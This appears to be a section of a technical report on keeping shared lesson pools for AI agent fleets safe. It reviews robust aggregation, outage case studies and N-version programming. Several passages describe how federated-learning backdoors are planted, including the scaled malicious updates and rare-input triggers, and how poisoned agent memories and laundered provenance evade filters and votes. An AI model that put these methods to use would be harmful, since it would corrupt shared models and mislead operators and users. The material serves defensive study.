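With five contributors, one of them bad, η is about 4.2. The honest updates in the example have a typical error of about 0.17, so the theorem requires a true value above roughly 0.7. The true value probably is that high, since the updates average 1.075. But η rises to about 21 when 10 of 100 contributors are bad, and to about 346 when 48 of 100 are. So when nearly half the contributors are bad, the theorem applies only if the honest ones agree almost perfectly.

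If these conditions hold, the update Krum chooses points in roughly the right direction on average. Under further technical conditions, training almost surely reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the variation among honest updates. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is accurate, or that it behaves well on every input.

Disagreement among honest contributors is a problem for the median too. *Fall of Empires*, a 2019 paper on attacks against these rules, gives an example with honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. If two bad contributors send −4 and −2, the median becomes −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average. The paper also proves that attackers who know the honest updates can sometimes make Krum pick a small step in the wrong direction.

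Adding contributors doesn't necessarily reduce the error caused by bad ones. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that part of the trimmed mean's error depends on the share of bad contributors and on how much data each contributor has, so this part doesn't shrink as the group grows if that share stays the same. It also shows that the trimmed mean's error rate is about the best possible.

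### Backdoors that one device can plant

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor rather than ruin the whole model. A model with a backdoor works normally except on certain inputs, where it does what the attacker wants. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors in a model that predicts the next word a person will type. They trained it on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as one participant and choosing 100 participants at random per round. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious."

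The attacker trains a copy of the model that has the backdoor but otherwise behaves normally. It then multiplies its update, by 100 in these tests, so that the change survives averaging. Late in training, the honest participants' updates nearly cancel out, so the new shared model is almost the same as the attacker's copy. After one attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary text.

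The backdoors faded as honest devices continued training. Those triggered by common phrases tended to disappear sooner, probably because honest users' text contained similar phrases and corrected the model. An attacker who controlled 8 of 80,000 participants could keep a backdoor working half the time on average. An attacker who only altered the training data, without multiplying the updates, needed far more participants. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

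Bagdasaryan and colleagues could also train the attacker's copy to pass the server's checks for unusual updates, despite the large multiplier. They found that Krum could make the attack stronger. Krum uses only one update per round, so if it picks the attacker's, no honest updates dilute it. Some systems use secure aggregation, which encrypts updates so that the server can see only their combination. This protects users' privacy but prevents the server from inspecting individual updates or applying rules such as Krum.

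In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) designed attacks that target rare inputs. In one test, they made an image model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few honest devices would have such pictures, so their updates would do little to correct the mistake, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it. The attacks worked when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of devices, even against Krum, Multi-Krum (a version that averages several selected updates) and limits on the size of updates. Attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest users with unusual data.

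### How many devices an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that much of this research assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard. Some studies had assumed that an attacker controlled 25% of devices, which would be 250 million phones out of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. The researchers considered at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who only alter data, and at most 0.01% for those who take over devices and write the updates themselves. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would be 100,000 phones, at a cost of about $2.5 million based on the paper's estimate of $25 each.

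The server also picks only a few devices per round. If 1 device in 10,000 is bad and the server picks 50, only about 1 round in 200 includes a bad one. With plain averaging and 0.01% of devices malicious, attacks reduced an image model's accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% and a shopping model's from 85.4% to 76.4%. The second drop is substantial, although the paper describes plain averaging as highly robust. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, realistic attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

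Norm-bounding is the cheapest of these defenses, because the server only has to measure the size of each update. More elaborate rules can be expensive in another way. The same paper compares several rules on the image task, with 1,000 devices that held different kinds of data:

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Mean | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
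| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum probably does so badly because it keeps only one device's update each round and discards the rest. Using it would reduce accuracy far more than the attacks it is meant to stop.

These results don't contradict the work on backdoors, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that try to lower a model's overall accuracy. They acknowledge in an appendix that an attacker can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defenses just by mislabeling data. They also assume that the company running the system can keep out fake devices, which may not be possible for a public pool of lessons.

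### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recent research suggests that backdoors may work less well in practice. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of both kinds under more realistic conditions. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unreliable or damaged the model's normal performance, which would make them easier to notice. Some earlier studies had assumed that several attackers take part in every round, but if a server picks 10 of 100 devices at random, an attacker would need to control at least 71 to have a 99% chance of getting 4 or more into a given round.

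Chen and colleagues also list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. Only three offer Krum or the related rule Bulyan, and the other eleven list no such protection. Companies may have decided that the elaborate rules' drawbacks outweigh their benefits, which Shejwalkar and colleagues' results suggest is often true.

Researchers continue to develop backdoors. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) presents one that blends in with honest updates and reports that it works against a range of defenses. A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), describes another that keeps working after the attackers stop taking part. Simple limits seem sufficient against attackers who control few devices and want to ruin a model's general accuracy. It is still unclear whether any defense can reliably stop backdoors triggered by rare inputs.

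### Lessons have no average and no size

These defenses are hard to apply to lessons because a server can't average written instructions. Krum avoids averaging but needs a meaningful distance between contributions. Software can convert sentences into lists of numbers and measure the distances between them, but these distances often reflect topic and wording more than what an agent should do. "Send the payment again" and "do not send the payment again" could easily end up closer together than two correct lessons in different words.

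Norm-bounding has no obvious equivalent for lessons either, because a lesson's length has little to do with the harm it does. Even one as short as "send it again" can be harmful. A bad lesson can also be offset only by the other lessons the agent retrieves, whereas a bad update can be offset by every other update in the round. One poisoned lesson in a pool of 10,000 may be the only one about a particular service.

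The closest equivalent to averaging is to have a model merge several lessons into one, as FederatedSkill's server does with edits from different clients. But no formula limits how much one contribution can change the merged text. A harmful influence can also survive in a form that filters don't recognize. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier rated summaries of toxic conversations as clean, but agents that read them wrote substantially more toxic replies than agents that read summaries of neutral conversations.

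Merging can also erase the record of who contributed what, which a server needs to limit each contributor's influence. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarizing can make text from an outside source look like a trusted memory. Filtering by source failed after summarization because the summary no longer identified the source. The paper's solution is to store the source with each memory and check it before the agent takes a risky action. The tests were small, with at most 96 malicious and 24 harmless cases per benchmark.

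### When the outlier is right

Suppose the device that sent 10 was honest and had seen something the other four hadn't. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum would still give its update little or no influence. Ignoring one unusual user does little harm to a keyboard model, but a pool of lessons is most valuable when it passes on a discovery that most agents haven't made. The first agent to find that a payment service returns 200 for failed payments is an outlier. If other agents voted on its lesson, most might reject it, because every 200 they had seen meant success.

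A pool could instead wait until several agents had independently reported the same fault. Krum's condition requires five contributors to tolerate one bad one, so five reports can serve as a rough threshold. If 1,000 agents each do 20 tasks a day, as in the earlier example, a fault that affects 1 task in 1,000 would produce five reports in about six hours, while one that affects 1 task in a million would take about 250 days.

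In either case, waiting for the fifth report means only four more failures if agents notice and report every one. That may be acceptable for a declined card but not for a command that deletes a customer's database. The pool could pass on a warning about the command after a single report and wait for more evidence before telling agents what to do instead. An attacker could still submit false warnings, but these usually do less damage than false instructions.

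### Votes and filters for text

Several recent methods filter or vote on what agents write. *SMSR* (2026) tests a defense in which an agent answers the same question several times with parts of its memory removed, and the system votes on the answers. If the system treats answers as the same only when their wording is identical, a minority of poisoned runs can win. For example, three poisoned runs that repeat "The limit is $50,000" beat five unpoisoned runs that each word "I don't know" differently.

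The paper compares this with a vote in which a judge first labels each answer by its content, so that differently worded versions count together. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios (93.3%) when the system compared wording and in 2 (13.3%) when it compared labels. Because these results come from a single run of 15 scenarios, the attack's true success rate with labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 38%. The method also depends on the judge recognizing a malicious answer.

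*D-Mem* (2026) uses a similar vote to improve ordinary answers. A model checks whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing ("Jan 2023" and "January 2023" match, for example) and ignores the third. This makes sense when a question has one answer that most attempts should find, but it would discard a discovery that only one agent had made.

Another approach is to remove suspicious agents before they vote. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) does this in discussions of multiple-choice questions. The fixed options make the votes easy to count, but a pool has no fixed list of possible lessons. The quality of the vote also depends on how well the system identifies the bad agents.

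*Persuasion from Within* (2026) tests language-model agents that use this kind of filter to reach agreement. It uses four agents, the minimum needed to tolerate one faulty computer under Pease and colleagues' theorem. Each honest agent's model scores all four responses, filters out unreliable ones and then chooses its next position. The paper doesn't assume that the original methods' guarantees still hold, because a language model makes that choice and may not follow a fixed rule. A persuasive message could therefore influence an honest agent in a way the mathematics doesn't cover.

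The strictest setting of the defense by Torres and colleagues judges each memory separately instead of using a vote. One model scores the memory from 0 to 1 on each of seven checklist items. The system rejects the memory if it scores below 0.6 on vulnerability to attack or if a combined score is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that text in the memory manipulated the first. A true lesson from a single agent can pass this test, but so can a false one that looks harmless.

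### Combining results instead of lessons

The federated methods are more useful for combining numbers about lessons than for combining the lessons themselves. Suppose five companies try the same lesson and report how much it changed their agents' success rates. Four report gains of 3, 4, 5 and 6 percentage points, while the fifth, which planted the lesson, reports 90. The mean is 21.6, but the median is 5. With five reports, the median stays within the range of the honest reports even if two companies lie. cq's confidence score counts every confirmation equally, so it lacks this protection.

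This would work only if the pool could make sure that each company counts only once, and if the companies could reliably tell which tasks had succeeded. It would work best for lessons that many agents use often. A lesson about a rare fault might produce only one or two results a year, so the pool would need to test it directly or have a person review it.

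## CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare: bad updates that reached every machine

Rules such as taking the median protect a shared model from a few bad contributors, but they don't help when the operator sends a bad update to every machine. The security company CrowdStrike did this in July 2024, Google Cloud in June 2025 and the network company Cloudflare in November 2025. In each case the update that triggered the failure was data, and it traveled by a faster route than new code. Lessons usually reach a fleet of agents the same way.

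### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors customers' computers for attacks through a program on each machine called the sensor. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which describe suspicious behavior, arrive separately in small data files. CrowdStrike released these files without a staged rollout so that sensors could keep up with new attacks.

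In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of its sensor that could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition for these detection rules listed 21 inputs that a rule could check, but the sensor supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch went unnoticed partly because the tests and the first rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

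On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one looked for a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program had approved both, but it relied on the definition, which listed 21 fields. When the sensor applied the new rule, it read past the end of its list of 20 values. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had trusted the rules partly because four earlier releases had worked. Those releases had not tested the 21st field, because none of them used it. Confirmations of a lesson can have the same weakness if they all come from similar tasks. The checking program relied on the same wrong definition as the rules. SAP's gate has a similar problem, since it checks a memory's accuracy only against the developer's note.

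The file went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Only Windows computers online during that time could receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

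### Google Cloud's blank policy

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check each request against the customer's permissions and usage limits. Each region has its own copy and its own policy database. But the limits apply worldwide, so a policy change reaches every database almost instantly.

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reprints Google's account of the outage. On May 29, 2025, Google added new checks on usage limits to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the release, so the faulty part went untested.

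On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and copies reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. Ventrata warned its customers that some payments might not go through.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had already built an off switch for the new checks, and they finished applying it within 40 minutes of the incident's start. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

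### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its models estimates whether each request comes from a bot, using features listed in a file. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to all the machines in its network (Cloudflare, 2025).

On November 18, Cloudflare changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the program that read the file had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file past that limit, and the program crashed instead of continuing with the previous file.

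Cloudflare was making the permission change one part of the database at a time, but any updated part could produce a bad file that went to the whole network. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too.

An agent pool could have the same gap in its staging. If an operator tests a new distilling model on 5% of sessions but sends the resulting lessons to every agent, the test affects the whole fleet.

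The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. By 13:37, engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They restored an older version across the network at 14:30, and all services were working again by 17:06.

Less than three weeks later, on December 5, another change caused failures for 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Engineers were gradually increasing a size limit to protect websites from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. This second change was minor and could have waited, but they made it through a system that releases changes everywhere at once, and it triggered the outage.

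The December outage also shows that turning something off can cause a failure if other parts of the system expect it to be there. This qualifies the idea, suggested by Waymo's response to flooded roads, that restrictions can go out quickly.

### A partial outage in 2026

Cloudflare had a related outage on February 20, 2026, although it began with new program code and did not reach every customer. Some customers use their own blocks of internet addresses with Cloudflare, which tells other networks where to send the traffic. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automatic task for removing blocks that customers no longer wanted. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selected them blank, so the server returned every block and the task began deleting them all.

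The task worked through the list gradually, withdrawing about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks (roughly 25%) in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. The slow pace gave people time to notice, but this was not a staged release because the task didn't check whether customers could still receive traffic before it moved on.

Cloudflare took much longer to repair the damage than to cause it, and restored the last blocks at 23:03 UTC. The report's summary gives a total of 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline puts the impact at 5 hours and 7 minutes.

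Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the task was part of Cloudflare's effort to prevent outages. It was meant to replace a risky manual procedure. A program that automatically removes outdated lessons from a pool carries a similar risk, since it could delete thousands of good ones before anyone looks. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. A pool could have a similar breaker that, for example, pauses any cleanup that tries to remove more than 5% of the lessons in a day.

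Both this outage and Google's began with a blank value. In an agent pool, a lesson with a blank scope should apply to no agent until someone fills in the scope. If the software treats a blank as "no limit," a lesson meant for one project could reach the whole fleet.

### Data that changes what a program does

| Outage | Data that triggered it | Time until the company withdrew or disabled it | Recovery |
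|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | A rule that used a 21st field | 78 minutes | About 99% of sensors after ten days |
| Google Cloud | A policy with blank fields | 40 minutes | Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in one region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A list of more than 200 features | 3 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |

All three companies released program code in stages. They sent data by a faster route because it had to be current, and perhaps because it seemed less dangerous. CrowdStrike emphasizes in its reports that its rules are configuration data, not code. But data can also make a program do something new, and each of these files did so, exposing a fault that was already on the machines.

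A lesson can likewise change how an agent behaves without any change to its model. A company may spend weeks testing a new model and then let a lesson reach every instance within seconds. Testing the agent with an empty pool reveals little about how it will behave once it starts reading lessons, just as Google's staged release did not test the policy that came two weeks later. Lessons therefore need their own staged release.

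The comparison has limits, because a program that can't read a file usually fails the same way every time, while an agent may ignore a confusing lesson or work around it. A bad lesson is therefore less likely to stop a whole fleet at once, but its damage is harder to see.

Cloudflare concluded that sending changes everywhere almost instantly is "rarely necessary." By spring 2026, it had built a system called Snapstone that releases data files and settings in stages. Each team decides in advance which measurements would show that a release is failing. If those measurements get worse, the system automatically restores the previous version. Some teams accept more false alarms to catch more faults.

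In one of Cloudflare's systems, free customers receive changes first and the most critical customers receive them last, so free customers bear more of the risk. CrowdStrike has also added stages to the release of its rules and lets customers decide when to receive them. Google promised to spread its global data gradually, even where there is a business reason to send it everywhere at once.

### When a trial is worth the delay

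A staged release delays good lessons as well as bad ones. Let *q* be the chance that a new lesson is bad. For each hour an agent has a lesson, a good one brings a gain of *g* and a bad one does harm of *h*. An operator can send the lesson to the whole fleet immediately or try it on a small group for a fixed time. Assume that the trial exposes every bad lesson, and that a bad lesson sent to everyone would be discovered after the same amount of time.

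The trial group has the lesson either way, so only the rest of the fleet matters. For each agent-hour of waiting, the operator avoids an expected harm of *qh* and gives up an expected gain of (1 − *q*)*g*. Holding the lesson back pays when

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*g*

which is the same as *q* > *g*/(*g* + *h*). The size of the fleet and the length of the trial change how much the operator gains or loses, but not whether waiting is better. The earlier estimate for the payment service, where a day's delay was worthwhile if more than about 1 lesson in 1,000 was bad, is the case in which *h* is 1,000 times *g*.

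Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents that work around the clock, and the operator tries each new lesson on 50 of them for a day. The other 950 agents then wait for a total of 22,800 agent-hours. If a good lesson saves $1 per agent-hour and a bad one costs $20, the expected results are:

| Chance that a lesson is bad | Harm avoided by waiting | Gain given up by waiting | Net result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
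| 2% | $9,120 | $22,344 | −$13,224 |
| 5% | $22,800 | $21,660 | +$1,140 |
| 10% | $45,600 | $20,520 | +$25,080 |

The break-even point is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An operator could estimate *q* from the share of past lessons it had to withdraw, although that misses bad lessons nobody noticed. It should also make separate estimates for different kinds of lessons. Advice on formatting a report can do little harm and could go out immediately, while advice on sending payments should usually wait.

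A trial may take less time than the harm from a bad lesson would last. If the trial takes *T* hours and a bad lesson sent to everyone would do harm for *D* hours, waiting is better when *qhD* > (1 − *q*)*gT*. The case for a trial is strong when a fault would crash machines, because a crash shows up quickly and can take a long time to repair.

Suppose a computer that crashes loses 24 hours of work, and a good detection rule is worth 0.1% of an hour's work for every hour it is in place. A one-hour trial is then worthwhile if more than about 1 rule in 24,000 causes a crash, so a short trial can make sense even for a company whose updates almost always work. These values are illustrative, and a rule is worth far more when attackers are already using the method it detects.

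### Errors too small for a trial to catch

The assumption that a trial exposes every bad lesson is reasonable for crashes, but not for small errors. Suppose a lesson lowers the success rate from 80% to 78%. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the difference to detect. Here *n* is 16 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.02², or 6,400 tasks with the lesson and another 6,400 without it. Even a test of this size would miss the drop about one time in five. If the lesson had no effect, the test would still report a difference about one time in 20.

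If each agent does 20 tasks a day, the 50 agents in the trial complete 1,000 a day and need more than six days to reach 6,400. Comparing them with all 950 other agents cuts the number of tasks needed from the trial group to about 3,500, which takes three and a half days. A one-day trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop. If it missed the drop and the operator released the lesson, the fleet would have about 400 more failures a day.

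This assumes that every task uses the lesson. If only one task in 20 does, the trial group produces 50 useful results a day and the test takes about 70 days. The operator also has to identify the tasks in the comparison group that would have used the lesson, because including the others would hide the effect. SkillClaw's nightly test drew on a benchmark of only 60 tasks, so it could detect large errors but not a drop of this size.

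If the trial catches a bad lesson with probability *c*, and the bad lessons it misses do harm for the usual *D* hours, waiting is worthwhile when *cqhD* > (1 − *q*)*gT*. Suppose one lesson in ten is bad, a bad lesson does as much harm per hour as a good one does good, and a one-day trial catches a third of the bad ones. The trial is then worthwhile only if a bad lesson would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 27 days, as a small error easily could.

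If a bad lesson would cause only small errors, the operator could reverse the groups. After a short trial to catch obvious faults, it would send the lesson to 950 agents and leave 50 without it. The comparison would take about as long as before, but most agents would have the lesson in the meantime. This is better if most lessons are good. It is a poor choice for a lesson that could cost customers a lot of money before the results are in.

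A busy pool may not have enough agents to test each lesson separately. If it receives 20 new lessons a day and each needs 50 agents for three and a half days, the trials would occupy 3,500 agents at any time, more than three times the size of the fleet. Agents could take part in several trials at once, but then an operator would have to work out whether one lesson or a combination had caused a failure.

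Rare disasters are even harder to find. If a lesson makes agents delete a customer's database in 1 task out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. A fleet that adopted the lesson and does 20,000 tasks a day would delete about two databases a day. An operator would do better to require a person's approval for deletions than to rely on a trial.

A trial can also miss a large error if it measures the wrong thing. In November 2025, the oversized file caused an older version of Cloudflare's program to give every request a bot score of zero, without producing any error messages. Websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors, but a trial on that version that counted only error messages would not have detected the problem. A trial could miss the unpaid orders in the payment example in the same way.

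A trial can also miss a fault if its agents don't use a lesson the way the rest of the fleet does. Tuber and Trumic report that Cloudflare's test data didn't match real use closely enough to reveal the fault in the cleanup task. Similarly, a bad payment lesson would pass a trial on agents that never buy anything. An operator can guard against this by counting how often the trial group uses a lesson and extending the trial until the count reaches a minimum.

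### Getting a correction to the machines

CrowdStrike had a good file ready after 78 minutes, but many affected computers couldn't receive it. The sensor's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts then, so the computers could crash again before they downloaded the replacement.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart their machines, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If restarting didn't work, customers could repair the machines by hand or with a specially prepared USB drive. Some machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and more than 97% of sensors were back online two days later. By July 29 the figure was about 99%, within the normal weekly variation.

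Attackers exploited the confusion with fake recovery instructions and fake updates. Corrections to a pool could attract the same kind of fraud. An instruction to stop using a lesson should need at least as much proof of its source as the lesson did. Otherwise, an attacker could forge one to remove good advice.

Agents should usually be easier to correct than crashed computers, because each new session can load the current pool. But a lesson such as "the memory service is unreliable, so don't use it" could keep agents from ever reading its correction. An operator can avoid this by having the program that starts each session load urgent corrections, rather than relying on agents to look for them.

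Cloudflare's systems now try to keep using the last good file when they can't read a new one. If there is no usable old file, they either continue with reduced functions or stop, whichever would do less harm. An agent that can't load its lessons could follow a similar rule. It might keep comparing products for a customer but refuse to confirm payments, because it would lack the warning about the misleading 200.

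The people who make the corrections also need tools that work during an outage. In November, many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page depended on a service that was down. Cloudflare's own security systems also slowed its engineers. The company has since created backup access for 18 important services and practiced using it in April 2026 with more than 200 employees. Agents that an operator uses to find and remove bad lessons should work without the pool, because the lesson they are looking for could mislead them too.

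A correction can cause new trouble if every machine acts on it at once, as the restarting programs did in Google's large region. Suppose an operator withdraws a bad lesson about payments and tells 1,000 agents to retry all the orders that failed. The agents could overload the payment service and cause more failures. Google plans to have programs wait for random and increasingly long periods between attempts, which would work for agents too.

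An engineer stopped Cloudflare's cleanup task, but that did not restore the address blocks the task had already withdrawn. Some customers could restore theirs through the control panel, but about 300 blocks had also lost other settings, which Cloudflare had to send to every machine again. Similarly, if a bad lesson about payments led agents to charge customers twice, the operator would need to find and refund each of those customers.

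### Turning outages into rules

Cloudflare now keeps a pool of lessons from such failures, called the Codex. The company's experts propose and discuss engineering standards, and each approved standard becomes one or more short rules. An AI reviewer checks every change to Cloudflare's code against these rules, and a person has to review any change that seems to break one.

One rule bans a shortcut that made the program crash in November when it received the oversized file. Cloudflare claims that the rules would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. This is plausible, but it's weak evidence that the rules work, because engineers wrote them after studying those outages. The number of serious faults that the reviewer catches in new code would be better evidence, but Cloudflare's account doesn't include it.

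Cloudflare adds rules to the Codex slowly, after experts have discussed them, but each rule then applies to all of the company's code. A mistaken rule would mostly waste reviewers' time, because the AI reviewer flags code for a second look and doesn't change it. Similarly, a pool could at first use its riskiest new lessons only to flag agents' planned actions for review, and later let those lessons change what the agents do.

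## Knight and Leveson's experiment: why copies fail together

The outages at CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare were common-mode failures among machines that ran the same software. An obvious remedy is to use machines that run different software. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s, but it has helped less than they hoped. The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another's work.

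### The hope behind N-version programming

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the programs at once and uses the answer that most of them give. Some safety systems compared the outputs of just two programs. Swedish State Railways did this for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

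The method can greatly reduce errors if the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input makes another's no more likely. Suppose three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000. Two or more would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²), so the majority would almost always be right.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people working alone on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes.

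### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

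Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level, and the result was far beyond that threshold.

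Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One program from Irvine failed 97 times, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In one case, the program had to use the angle between three points to decide whether they lay on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180.

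### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical.

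In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether the programs failed independently. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with 6 for their own, and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

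The critics had a better point about Knight and Leveson's definition of failure, which counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. When the answers differ, a system could notice the disagreement and stop. Stopping is little help to a missile defense system, but an agent that handles payments can usually stop and ask a person, so its most dangerous errors are those its reviewer also accepts.

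Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless. In their reply, they reported that single programs failed on average on about 700 inputs per million, while groups of three programs that voted failed on about 40. The programs' individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed on about 1 per million if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method where failures must be extraordinarily rare, as in the critical systems of airliners.

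### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if nobody copies anything. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

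joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the rate of joint failure would be if failures were independent. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and half of all programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. They actually both fail on 2% × 0.5², or 0.5%, which is 50 times as many. Voting among three programs doesn't help, because the majority also fails on half of the hard inputs. If 60% of programs failed on each hard input, the majority of three would fail on about 65% of them, and adding more programs would raise that rate.

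Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by deliberately different methods. They showed that such programs should fail together less often, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. In theory, they could fail together even less often than if they failed independently.

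In the example above, suppose a second method also has trouble with 2% of inputs. If none of these inputs are hard for the first method, the two programs never fail together. If half of them are, the joint failure rate is 0.25%, which is better than 0.5% but still 25 times the independent rate. The joint rate falls below the independent rate only if fewer than 1 in 50 of the first method's hard inputs are also hard for the second. Different methods are therefore worth having, but an operator shouldn't assume that using them has eliminated joint failures without measuring the overlap.

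### The beta factor: an agent and its reviewer

Engineers use a simpler calculation when they can estimate how many failures have a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with much of the early work on such failures, which can cancel the benefit of backup equipment. In the beta-factor model, described in ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a share β of each unit's failures comes from a common cause and the rest are random. If each of two units fails with probability *p*, then

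joint failure rate ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of tasks, and a second agent that reviews its work also fails on 1%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of tasks. If a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause they share, both fail on 0.1% + 0.9² × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. The last column below applies this to a fleet that does 20,000 tasks a day and makes 200 mistakes.

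| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Joint failure rate | Mistakes per day that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 22 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 100 |
| 100% | 1.00% | 200 |

Even when β is small, the common cause can account for most of the missed mistakes. At 10%, it accounts for about 20 of the 22. A second reviewer with the same weakness would only reduce the total to about 20.

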